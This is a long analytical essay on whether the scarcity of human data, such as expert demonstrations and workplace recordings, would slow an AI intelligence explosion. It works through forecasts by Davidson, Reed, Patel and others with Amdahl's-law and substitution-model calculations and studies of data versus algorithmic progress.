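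Coding is unusual because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself, whereas text about other jobs mostly describes the work. Reed compares training on such descriptions to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. He gives the example of the board game Dominion, for which the internet has plenty of strategy advice. A model that has read this advice can write more of it, but its training rewarded text that looked right, not winning. A company could easily fix this for Dominion by programming the game and letting a model play it millions of times. Nobody knows how to do the same for raising money from investors, another of Reed's examples.

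Reinforcement learning still needs records, because a model learns nothing from a task it never solves. In his June essay, Patel explains that companies buy expert demonstrations to give the model an initial chance of solving the task. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers and scoring rubrics and explain their reasoning. One recruiter advertises for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files.

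Companies also repair weaknesses one at a time. Reed says that an engineer at the environment builder Mechanize spends about a week on each environment, which corrects a single failure observed in a leading model. Reed doubts that anyone will reach superintelligence this way. AI engineers could build environments much faster, but from inside a data centre they can't speed up the observation of a failure that happens in a restaurant kitchen or a negotiation.

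Patel takes the companies' spending as evidence of what they expect. An automated AI researcher doesn't need to make PowerPoint slides, so a company that expected to have one soon, and expected it to solve learning, would have little reason to teach today's models consulting skills. But the company might want to sell those skills in the meantime. Patel points out that inefficient training can pay well, because a company teaches a model a common task once and then sells that skill across billions of sessions.

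That works for tasks that many customers share. Patel's counterexample comes from a biologist who examines slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembles one. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem that a model could easily learn. Patel thinks this misses the difficulty, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist's next small task would need another custom model. People are valuable because they learn such tasks from a few remarks by a colleague.

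### How far AI is from learning like a person

Patel's estimate of the gap in training text between humans and models is close to Davidson's. At about 2,000 words an hour, a person takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, and a training set of 100 trillion tokens is 500,000 times as large.

The ratio falls to about 1,000 if one also counts everything a person sees and feels, which Patel puts at up to hundreds of billions of tokens. He doesn't think sensory data explains the difference. Deaf people who rely on sign language and reading take in far fewer words than hearing people, and blind people miss most visual data, yet both have the same general intelligence as everyone else.

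Patel argues that evolution didn't do most of a person's training in advance, because the genome has no room for that much learned knowledge. The human genome is about 3 gigabytes, of which 1% or 2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution may have found very good settings for learning, but it doesn't explain why AI needs so much data for each further skill, when an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors.

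Larger models do learn more from each example, so companies could try to close the gap by building them bigger. Patel uses DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study to show how little this would achieve. The study fitted a model's error in predicting text to this formula:

error = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and E, A and B are constants. If a company has divided its compute optimally between size and data, the size term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the data term. In an infinitely large model the size term would vanish, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without changing the total error. The company could then use about 8.5 times less data, which Patel rounds to 10. Either figure is far smaller than a gap of thousands or more, so he concludes that people learn in a fundamentally different way from today's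 models.

Davidson can accept this conclusion because he doesn't expect the improvement to come from size. In Forethought's essay, he expects an intelligence explosion to make AI at least as sample-efficient as people. He suggests that AI researchers might find better training algorithms or an entirely new approach, or get more from each real example by having AI produce variations on it.

The remaining route is in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from its prompt without changing its weights. It already needs far fewer examples than training does, but it is less flexible than human learning and doesn't last as long. Davidson thinks it would have to store what it learns in an internal form richer than words. He is optimistic about the routes together but unsure about training algorithms alone.

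Reed's objection that even the best learner needs some data applies to all of these methods on the day the explosion ends. How long it matters depends on how much data the new learner needs and how fast companies can collect it. If the learner needs to watch one accountant for only a few weeks, the lack of an archive of accountants at work hardly matters.

### Trained networks and learning algorithms

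Davidson calls the generalisation of reinforcement learning "fairly limited", and Reed says he has seen no compelling evidence that it is better than that. Neither gives a figure. Redwood Research estimates that the easy-to-check software tasks AI can handle are about 20 times as long as the hard-to-check ones. This also suggests limited generalisation, though the estimate compares tasks within one field.

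They disagree about what follows from this. Forethought's essay distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network that has learned chess is useless at Go, but AlphaZero, the algorithm behind such networks, can master both games. Researchers developed the Transformer for language, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. A physicist can't practise medicine, but the same brain could have learned either subject. Davidson therefore expects the AI that emerges from an explosion to have a learning algorithm that can master most jobs, but not to know how to do them already.

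The examples differ in how much they support this. AlphaZero moved between games with exact rules, which a computer can simulate perfectly, whereas Reed's argument is about work that nobody can simulate. The Transformer has been used in robots, but it doesn't learn to control them as efficiently as people do. According to Patel, companies have collected millions of hours of robot demonstrations and still can't get robots to do complex, open-ended tasks, although a person can learn to operate the same machines by remote control within hours. For Davidson's forecast to come true, an algorithm has to both work in new fields and learn from few examples there.

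Human learning does both. Evolution shaped it for hunting and gathering, but people also use it to learn algebra and accounting. Davidson adds that AI companies have an advantage over evolution because they can look for transfer deliberately. They could develop a method on coding and mathematics, test it on a very different task, such as playing World of Warcraft or using a government's old IT system, and keep changing it until it worked there too.

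Reed doubts that this search can succeed. The automated researchers need a varied set of real problems on which to compare learning algorithms, and he thinks a data centre doesn't contain one. His objection would be decisive if the data centre were sealed, but the AI companies in Davidson's scenario would have the internet, paid experts, customers who already use their AI and at least a few real-world tasks for testing. A few tasks may be enough to choose a good algorithm, even if they are far too few to teach an AI every job.

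The two camps have come close to agreeing on a test. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discussed whether training on games, code and simulations might transfer to work where data is hard to collect. Narayanan said that significant transfer, or a truly convincing simulation, would be strong evidence against his thesis. Cotra pointed out that outsiders can't measure such transfer well, because they can't tell whether a task is new to a model without knowing what it was trained on.

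### What simulations leave out

One of Reed's two objections to practising in simulation is that AI can't judge success at work it doesn't yet understand. He cites a finding about SWE-bench, the standard test of bug fixing, that the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading. An AI company could raise its score for a long time without producing more code that maintainers would accept. However, asking the maintainers revealed this gap, and a company can train on their verdicts. The example shows that some real verdicts are necessary, but it doesn't show how many a company would need.

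Narayanan and Kapoor describe a worse case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed highly accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness. A more careful developer could have caught this mistake without testing the tool in a hospital, but Epic found out how badly the tool performed only after hospitals used it.

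Reed's other, more fundamental objection draws on economists such as Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring out knowledge no planner could collect. What customers will pay for a new product depends on choices they haven't made yet. That information doesn't exist until the product goes on sale, so an AI couldn't get it earlier even if companies hid nothing from it. Reed compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He plans his strategy for weeks, but the other players make the plan worthless within minutes.

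Human founders lack this information too. They launch a product, see who buys it and adjust. An AI that learned from the results as well as they do would be at no disadvantage, and it could run many launches at once. Reed's point about markets shows that AI has to enter them, but doesn't by itself show that AI would need longer than a good human founder.

Self-driving cars are the best-known evidence of how long such learning takes. Narayanan and Kapoor compare them with AlphaZero, which taught itself chess in hours. Cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data for the next version. The loop took more than two decades because each round could go only slightly further than the last without endangering people. In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan stressed that the harm errors can cause is a separate obstacle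 from scarce data. He suggested that AI research assistants succeeded before AI shopping assistants because a flawed report does less harm than a wrong purchase.

The industry's own view is mixed. Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that there is "no substitute" for driving without a person in the car, even though it has also simulated tens of billions of miles. Waymo has a commercial reason to stress this, since few rivals have driven nearly as far. But it also relies on simulation to find rare dangers before its cars meet them on the road. A model trained with Google's Gemini helps in situations far outside Waymo's usual driving data, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. This is a modest example of general training making up for missing experience in a particular job.

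Recent research suggests that simulation can replace much more human driving data than the industry's history implies. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a driving model entirely in simulation, where it drove 1.6 billion kilometres among copies of itself. They still had to supply human judgment by separately tuning the nine rewards used to score its driving.

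Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) dropped the elaborate scoring in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. Their simulated driver earned a point for reaching its destination and lost one for hitting something or leaving the road. Drivers trained this way were effective but aggressive, squeezing through narrow gaps where a person would wait. So the researchers first trained a simple model to imitate a small sample of human driving, then repeated the simulated training with a penalty for departing too far from the imitator's behaviour. This second stage covered about 63 years of simulated driving and ran on one consumer graphics card.

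To test the results, they put each driver into 10,000 new nine-second scenes where the other road users followed paths recorded from real traffic.

| Training method | Human driving data | Scenes with a collision the driver caused |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| Imitation only | 52 days | 1.6% |
| Simulation only | None | 2.1% |
| Simulation plus a human example | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
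| Simulation plus a human example | 30 hours | 0.8% |

This result counts against Reed's view. Simulation alone missed something about how people behave, as he would predict, but half an hour of recordings supplied most of it, and 60 times as much data didn't reduce collisions further. However, the driver left the road more often with the small sample, in 1.4% of scenes compared with 0.6% with simulation only.

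The experiment also used real-world data beyond the half hour. Waymo's recordings supplied the road maps and every vehicle's starting position, which made the simulator realistic from the start. A driver that causes a collision in 0.7% of nine-second scenes also causes one about every 21 minutes, far too often for a company to put it on the road. Cornelisse and colleagues showed that AI can learn ordinary driving conventions from very little data, but they didn't test the long, cautious work of making a car reliable, which Narayanan and Kapoor think accounts for most of the delay.

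### Three hundred years of experience in four months

Even if Davidson is right that the explosion produces an AI that learns as efficiently as a person, that AI would still need data from real work. He estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job (333 by exact calculation). Covering 1,000 jobs would take a million people. Paying them $50 an hour for 170 hours a month would cost $34 billion for the four months, so money would probably not be the obstacle.

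Three hundred years recorded in parallel differ from one long career, though, because no recording lasts more than four months. The recordings would show a manager hiring someone but not whether the choice worked out two years later. Reed's argument that learning from the real world happens in serial time, one thing after another, is strongest here. Old files could supply many of the outcomes, but they rarely show how the person reached the decision.

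Reed also expects recordings to be harder to use than they sound. Transformer asked him to imagine every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, narrating their work and answering the AI's questions. He suspected that AI would need months of such data at first, that the first attempt would fail, and that companies would then need more time to learn how to train on it. He thinks delays like these would add several years to a takeoff. The limit he describes is therefore temporary, although no cleverness inside a data centre can remove it.

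Davidson accepts that AI would more slowly learn jobs that only one person holds, by shadowing that person as an apprentice does. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how much organisations leave unwritten, a lot of complex work is like this. Patel expected learning from deployment to bring diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth would probably see little that the others had missed. If so, AI would need to work in many places to learn most of a profession, but perhaps not everywhere or for decades.

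### Companies that won't share

Davidson is less sure that organisations would allow the recording. Many companies depend on knowledge their rivals don't have, and an AI that learned it could end up working for those rivals. He notes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

His first answer is that AI companies could buy the knowledge. An AI that combined it with cheap labour and used it throughout the economy would earn far more than the owner could, so the company could offer her more than her expected future profits, perhaps in its own shares. She might still refuse because she enjoys running her business or hopes for a better price.

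In a footnote, Davidson shows how holding out could be rational. Three companies supply bread, butter and cheese to the sandwich industry, and each makes $1 a year. If all three sold their knowledge to an AI company, the industry's profits would rise from $3 to $9. If only two sold, profits would rise to $5, but the third company would control the one scarce ingredient and could take $4. The two that sold would be left with $1 between them, less than the $2 they started with, so no pair wants to sell alone. A deal among all three is unstable because each would get $3 from an equal split, but any one could get $4 by pulling out.

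The AI company could avoid this trap with an offer that takes effect only if all three accept. Whoever refused would then keep $1 instead of gaining $3. But in a real industry with hundreds of firms, a single owner could block such an offer. Davidson is also unsure how realistic his example is.

He puts more weight on exclusive deals. An AI company would train a version of its AI on one customer's data and promise that this version would work only for that customer. The customer would keep its advantage, though an AI would now hold it instead of the staff. Each AI would learn more slowly, because it would learn from one firm and not from the whole industry. That is close to the separate learning in each organisation that Narayanan and Kapoor predict, but a sufficiently efficient learner could still learn a job from one firm, as new employees do.

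Exclusive deals could also fail if customers don't trust the AI company's promise or if employees refuse to train their replacements. Davidson is less worried about privacy law, because companies already store sensitive data with cloud providers and could train the AI inside their own systems. He thinks refusal wouldn't last in competitive industries once one firm adopted AI and began to undercut the others. This argument doesn't apply to tax offices or public hospitals, which have no competitors.

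Reed suggests that an AI company that can't buy the data might take over one industry after another, or build its own factories and pay the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. The company would then no longer need other businesses to agree to sell, but building factories takes years and a lot of money, so the pace would again depend on the physical economy. Until then, he thinks, organisations with good records of real work have more bargaining power than they realise, and he suggests that Europe holds many such records because of its long history in science and industry.

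Jobs also change as AI takes over parts of them, a difficulty Reed credits Bradley with raising. If AI handles routine insurance claims, the people who remain spend their time on disputes and fraud, but recordings from the year before contain little of either. An AI that needs 300 years of experience would always be training on an outdated version of the job, whereas one that learns as quickly as a new colleague could keep up.

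## How assumptions about data change the computed speedup

The simple calculations below illustrate how much the disagreement about data matters. They are not forecasts, because nobody has measured their inputs. Most start from a speedup of 25, Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess for a superhuman AI researcher.

### Work that stays at human pace

Suppose a year of software progress includes some work that AI can't hurry, such as waiting for experts to record demonstrations, and that AI gets through everything else 25 times as fast. If the slow work took up a share s of the original year, then

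overall speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/25)

If the slow work makes up 10% of a year's work, it still takes 36.5 days. The other 328.5 days shrink to about 13, so a year's progress takes about 50 days, an overall speedup of 7.4.

| Share of time at human pace | Speedup if AI does the rest 25 times as fast | Speedup if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | No limit |
| 5% | 11.4 | 20 |
| 10% | 7.4 | 10 |
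| 20% | 4.3 | 5 |

The share of human-paced work matters less when AI speeds up the rest by less. If AI does the rest only 5 times as fast, a 5% share lowers the overall speedup from 5 to 4.2. AI 2027's takeoff supplement gives a speedup of 2,000 for superintelligence. At that level, one hour of human-paced work in a 2,000-hour working year halves the overall speedup.

This affects the supplement's dates because dividing the human-only time by the speedup shortens all of the work, including any data collection. The next table uses the supplement's median estimates, leaves out the chance that there is no gap between coder and researcher, and assumes that part of the human-only time is not sped up.

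| Stage | People alone | With AI, nothing at human pace | 1% at human pace | 10% at human pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 4.8 months | 5.2 months | 9 months |
| From there to an AI vastly better than any human researcher | 19 years | 3.6 months | 5.8 months | 26 months |
| From there to superintelligence | 95 years | 1.9 months | 13 months | 9.6 years |

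A 1% share hardly changes the first stage but makes the last one seven times as long. The bottom right figure is probably too pessimistic, because a company can collect data on a thousand jobs at once. The length of the company's wait is what matters, and a thousand people might record ten thousand hours in only a week.

### The dispute over Amdahl's law

Computer scientists call the formula above Amdahl's law. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, used it to criticize the AI 2027 forecast in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). The forecast predicts that work that would take humans alone more than a century will be done in a few years, which he thought possible only if AI sped up nearly every detail of the work. Besides experiments, that work includes collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. He expected fields such as law and business planning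 to each need their own way of making synthetic data and checking answers, probably with help from experts in the field.

The supplement had already answered a simpler version of this argument by saying that better-chosen experiments can make up for a slow step. Newman replied that this answer treats progress as the product of two factors, whereas AI research involves many activities that can't all compensate for one another. He imagined 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is little help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays at human pace, and the speedup can't exceed 100-fold.

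Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that a superhuman AI researcher is by definition at least as good as the best people at every part of the job, and 30 times as fast. It would therefore do even those ten activities 30 times as fast, which raises the limit to 3,000. Newman accepted that he had misread the milestones. He still had doubts about how soon AI could meet such a demanding standard, and about how large the speedups would be under a lower one.

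Greenblatt's reply works for anything a person does by thinking or typing, but not for human data, because an expert takes just as long to record a demonstration for a fast AI as for a slow one. He thought expertise outside machine learning and software would basically never matter for building more capable AI, except perhaps for getting data from people, and he didn't expect AI to need that in the end.

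Another commenter argued that AI would choose methods without slow steps, and compared this to how people built an aircraft 50,000 times heavier than the largest bird. Judging by evolution, which takes millions of years, building one within a thousand years might have seemed impossible, but people did it by ignoring every method that slow. Newman doubted that AI with today's uneven abilities could plan around its own weaknesses so well.

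Whether a method that uses less human data is better depends on how much AI speeds up the rest of the work. Suppose the usual method spends 10% of its time waiting for human data, while an alternative spends only 1% but achieves half as much with the same work. If AI does everything else 5 times as fast, the usual method is better, with a speedup of 3.6 against 2.4. If AI does it 25 times as fast, the alternative is better, with a speedup of 10.1 against 7.4. A company could therefore be right to spend billions on human data now even if it should switch later, so its present spending is weak evidence that it will always need the data.

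### Counting the same delay twice

AI 2027's speedups cover the whole research process, so lowering them to allow for data may count the same delay twice. At an overall speedup of 25, a year's research takes 4% of a year, so work that still proceeds at human pace must have taken less than 4% of the original time. A forecaster who thinks that share is 10% should therefore reject the figure of 25 rather than accept it and then reduce it to 7.4.

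The speedup of 25 may not cover all data collection, though. Commenting on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Lifland said the speedup should cover the work of a company's researchers and engineers, but that data collection by others should probably be "treated separately". He was also unsure whether he and Kokotajlo had been right to leave out the synthetic data that new models generate. If the speedup covers only the staff's work, it includes the time researchers spend cleaning data but perhaps not the time they spend waiting for contractors. A separate allowance for contractors would then be fair. But respondents to one of the surveys behind the 25 were asked about the pace of AI progress as a whole, so they may have already allowed for contractors.

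### When research can stand in for data

Amdahl's law treats the slow work as fixed. In practice, a company short of demonstrations might get by with fewer if it put more research into its training methods. Economists represent this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity formula, which the AI Futures Model also uses to combine coding labour with compute. For data, it would be

speedup = [w × D^ρ + (1 − w) × R^ρ]^(1/ρ)

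D is the supply of human data and R is research effort, both measured relative to today, and w is the weight of data. As before, ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, enough research makes up for having no human data. If ρ is 0, more research always helps, though each doubling of research effort slightly less than doubles the speed. If ρ is negative, a fixed supply of data caps the speedup, and the cap gets lower as ρ gets more negative.

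The table gives data a weight of 0.1 and raises research effort 25 times.

| ρ | Speedup with human data fixed | Ceiling with unlimited research | Speedup if human data doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.1 | None | 19.4 |
| −0.5 | 12.8 | 100 | 15.9 |
| −1 | 7.4 | 10 | 11.6 |
| −2 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 6.1 |

At ρ = −1, the formula becomes Amdahl's law with a 10% share. At ρ = −2, doubling research effort again would add less than 1% to the speedup, while doubling the supply of human data would almost double it. A company in that position would put nearly all its extra money into data.

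More money might solve much of the problem. Davidson told Transformer that "The market economy will find a way." Better algorithms also effectively raise D if they let a model learn more from each example. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues which argued that most algorithmic progress does this. If so, holding D fixed while research effort grows 25-fold is too pessimistic. If D also grows 25-fold, as models without a separate input for data in effect assume, the speedup is 25 whatever the value of ρ.

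Nobody has measured ρ for human data. Measuring it would require seeing how progress changes when a company has more or less data for the same research effort, but companies have been increasing both together. Human data also has no natural unit that covers both a thousand quick ratings and one expert's week-long recording.

Companies don't publish what they spend on data, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found almost no estimates. Spending figures would help set the weight on human data. If a company minimizes its costs, each input's share of its budget equals the percentage by which progress rises when that input grows by 1%. A weight of 0.1 therefore implies that about a tenth of the research budget goes to human data. But ρ depends on how that share changes as data becomes scarcer, so one year's accounts wouldn't be enough to estimate it.

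The evidence is poor even for computing power, which is much easier to count than data. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well research labour can replace compute, using changes in their relative prices. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both co-authored, calls the findings inconclusive. It suggests the cheap alternative of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Such a survey could also cover a doubling of expert demonstrations.

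In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues against borrowing a value from the rest of the economy, where estimates for labour and capital run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Those estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones.

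Studies covering longer periods find values of ρ closer to 0. Davidson cites the economist Chad Jones's explanation that firms gradually invent ways of working that use more of whatever is plentiful. A factory that doubles its workforce but not its machines is crowded at first, then reorganises. Fast AI might reorganise research within days or weeks. For compute, Davidson put ρ between −0.2 and 0. At −0.2, the example with fixed human data gives a speedup of about 16, so data would be only a minor obstacle. But his reasons apply only partly to data, because reorganising research around a shortage of demonstrations requires another way to teach the same skill, and it isn't clear that one exists for research taste.

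A commenter on Davidson's essay pointed out that such ceilings depend on the starting point. The commenter imagined a world with today's computers but only one AI researcher, a slow thinker called Bob. With a ρ of about −0.4, the formula implies that billions of superintelligent AIs could work only about four times as fast as Bob, but ordinary companies already work much faster than that. The ceilings for data have the same problem. If human data is already so scarce that its true weight is 0.5, the speedup at ρ = −1 is 1.9 instead of 7.4.

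### A human share that shrinks

The work that needs people may also shrink as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this by dividing AI research into tasks AI can do and tasks only people can do. In the model, human researchers concentrate on the tasks AI can't do, and extra work on some tasks partly makes up for too little on others.

If 10% of research tasks need people, his estimate of how well tasks substitute for one another (equivalent to a ρ of about −0.64) implies that research output could reach at most about 370 times what people would produce alone. If tasks couldn't substitute for one another at all, the limit would be 10 times. Halving the share of tasks that need people raises the 370-fold limit about sixfold, so how fast that share shrinks matters more than its present size.

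In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires the share of tasks only people can do to shrink fast enough and AI's research output per unit of compute to grow fast enough. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. Growth in output per unit of compute is the weaker of the two in 80% of them, which suggests that tasks only people can do are usually not the main obstacle. But he estimates how fast their share shrinks from the growing length of the software and research tasks AI can complete, and his model has no separate input for data. If AI never learns to replace people's demonstrations or judgments, the share eventually stops shrinking and the limit on the speedup stops rising.

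### Equal and growing handicaps

Progress keeps accelerating as long as each step takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first step takes 6 months and each later step takes 0.7 times as long as the previous one. The steps then take 6, 4.2, 2.9 months and so on, and even infinitely many of them would take only 20 months in total.

If a data shortage makes every step take 1.5 times as long, the first three steps take 9, 6.3 and 4.4 months, and the total for all steps is 30 months. This is the equal handicap that Davidson describes for Forethought.

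The handicap could also grow with each step. The first step would have none, the second would take 1.5 times as long as it otherwise would, the third 2.25 times, and so on. Each step would then take 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times as long as the one before. The first four steps would last 6, 6.3, 6.6 and 6.9 months, and the total would grow without limit. Ten steps would take about 75 months, compared with 19 without the handicap.

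The acceleration can continue even if the handicap grows. If the handicap grows by 20% per step, each step takes 0.84 times as long as the last and the total is 37.5 months. The acceleration ends only if the handicap grows by more than about 43% per step. This threshold is lower if the acceleration is weaker to begin with. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, where each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the last, growth of just over 3% per step is enough to end the acceleration.

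The handicap could also grow for a while and then disappear, as Davidson expects the paradigm tax to do once AI learns efficiently. If it grows by a factor of 1.5 per step until the fourth step and then vanishes, the first four steps take 26 months, each a little longer than the last, and the remaining steps take less than five months in total. The overall time of 31 months is close to the 30 months for an equal handicap, but progress would show no sign of acceleration for the first two years.

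Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise an argument by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI that is the closest published match to a growing handicap. Erdil and Barnett think r, the number of software doublings from each doubling of research, is probably near or below 1 after counting the need for data and for compute to run experiments. If r starts above 1, they expect it to fall below 1 before software becomes ten times as efficient. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that these needs matter but expect r to stay well above 1. Erdil and Barnett consider data and compute together, so their argument doesn't show how much of the slowdown would come from data.

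| View | Equivalent assumption | Result in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Human data grows in step with research effort | Speedup stays at 25 |
| AI 2027 | AI soon replaces most human data, so the human-paced share nearly vanishes | Speedup close to 25 |
| Davidson, for Forethought | An equal handicap at every step | 30 months instead of 20 |
| Erdil and Barnett | A handicap that grows until progress stops accelerating | No limit to the total time |
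| Reed | Most skills outside coding need data that arrives at human pace | A ceiling of 5 to 20 on how fast AI gains those skills, if the share is 5% to 20% |

Reed's view fits least well because his main claim isn't about the speed of AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes a version of its model that fits his view better by separating the narrow abilities that help AI find better algorithms from the broad abilities that other work requires. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so they can accelerate while a shortage of data holds the broad ones back. AI research could then go 25 times as fast while AI's ability to run a hospital improved only four times as fast.

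## How much past software progress came from better data

All of these calculations assume how much human data contributes. Past software progress provides a partial check, because takeoff models extrapolate it and better training data contributed to it. If much of that progress came from filtering the internet or buying experts' work, automated researchers would need new material, or a substitute for it, to continue the trend.

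Much of the debate starts from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Between 2012 and 2023, that compounds to a factor of about 22,000. The estimate comes from comparing existing models, so progress can't be reliably attributed to particular innovations, and the effect of better algorithms is hard to separate from that of the growth in compute over the same years.

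### The case that data did most of the work

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that forecasters should stop treating everything other than compute as algorithms. His main example compares two open models, Llama 2 and the newer Qwen3. Their architecture and training setup are practically identical, but matching Qwen3's performance with Llama 2's kind of data would take orders of magnitude more compute. Millidge attributes Qwen3's advantage to its larger training dataset, which included vast numbers of synthetic maths, coding and multiple-choice questions aimed at the skills that benchmarks test.

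He compares this to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores, and to a child whose parents have drilled her for one exam since birth. Llama 2 probably contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. The comparison also suggests that the source of the gains matters for takeoff, because drilling works for skills that somebody thought to drill, and an intelligence explosion would soon need others.

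Millidge says he has little hard evidence. He also sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more than they did from 2022 to 2024, when companies mostly scaled up and improved their data.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, reached a similar view by asking whether the measured pace is believable. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he guesses that software now improves about 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that pace DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient. Their designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large, and Ho attributes most of it to data.

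Ho finds the argument strongest for synthetic data and for distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities using 3% of the training compute. Ho notes that this overstates the saving, because the 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. A company at the frontier also has no larger model to learn from. Ho isn't sure the numbers support the argument either, since some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

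Reed cites both Ho and Millidge as evidence that sample efficiency has not improved much. If models need less compute because data got better, the past trend gives little reason to expect an algorithm that learns from a handful of examples.

### The reply that it still counts

One commenter in the online discussion *We run out of data in 2028-2031* answers the claim that most algorithmic progress is data progress with "Yep. Still counts though." The commenter says AI companies find a valuable skill that their models lack, build data or environments for it, and put these into the next training run. The commenter expects this pipeline to speed up because AI is already starting to automate it.

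Ryan Greenblatt makes a narrower point about text, similar to Patel's earlier one. He says automated researchers could test each new data filter or mixture by training a model on the result, which wouldn't take much research taste because every test produces a score.

 

The argument is stronger for filtering than for expert work. A filter selects from a finite stock of text, but when a company buys demonstrations from a surgeon or a banker, the research often costs less than the demonstrations.

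Better data is also hard to separate from better algorithms. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that AlphaGo Zero generated its own training games, so an algorithm produced its data. Forecasters of an intelligence explosion would learn more from asking whether people had to supply the data than from asking whether to credit data or algorithms.

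### Swapping old datasets for new ones

Millidge proposed testing his claim by training old and new model designs on old and new data, with compute held fixed. Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe, starting with GPT-2 and ending with OLMo 2, and a public dataset. The oldest dataset consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole internet and uses much more sophisticated filtering.

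They trained combinations of these with up to 10^19 arithmetic operations per run, enough for a model of roughly 300 million weights at the usual ratio of text to weights. They scored the models on ten sets of fairly easy questions, mostly multiple choice. At the largest budget, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7.

If the gains from better data and a better recipe were independent, using both would multiply efficiency by 44. But Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years. Data's share of that gain therefore depends on which change is counted first. Counting data first gives it a factor of 12 and leaves 1.25 for the recipe, while counting the recipe first leaves data a factor of about 4. Measured in doublings of efficiency, data's share is between 52% and 92%.

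The experiment probably understates the value of training recipes, whose main contribution may have been to make very large training runs possible. It may also overstate the value of filtering, because a small model has little capacity to spare for low-quality data.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested that second possibility with models of 15 million to 7 billion weights. For their main comparison, they drew 670 million tokens from the web archive Common Crawl and applied five standard filters, the strictest of which kept about 2%. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute, but it beat all five filtered versions with models of at least 330 million weights and enough passes over the data.

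Extrapolating from larger samples, Mohri and colleagues predict that training on the full archive of 240 trillion tokens could beat training on a standard filtered version at around 10^30 operations, which is hundreds or thousands of times the compute of the largest recent training runs. Since compute grows slowly in a software explosion, filtering could keep helping throughout one, though perhaps by less than small experiments suggest.

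### Removing one invention at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed individual innovations from a small modern Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. They also trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million weights alongside LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced. They used the same web text to train all the models.

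Most single innovations saved less than a factor of two. The switch from LSTMs mattered far more, and its value grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues fitted each design's prediction error to

error = 1.9 + A / C^a

where C is training compute and A is a constant for each design. The exponent a was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. Each tenfold increase in its compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The advantage was 8-fold at one level of error in the experiments and 29-fold at a lower one.

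Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, all the innovations together cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 3,360. The Transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and amount of training text account for 88% of this reduction, counted in doublings. Both save more compute when companies train with more of it.

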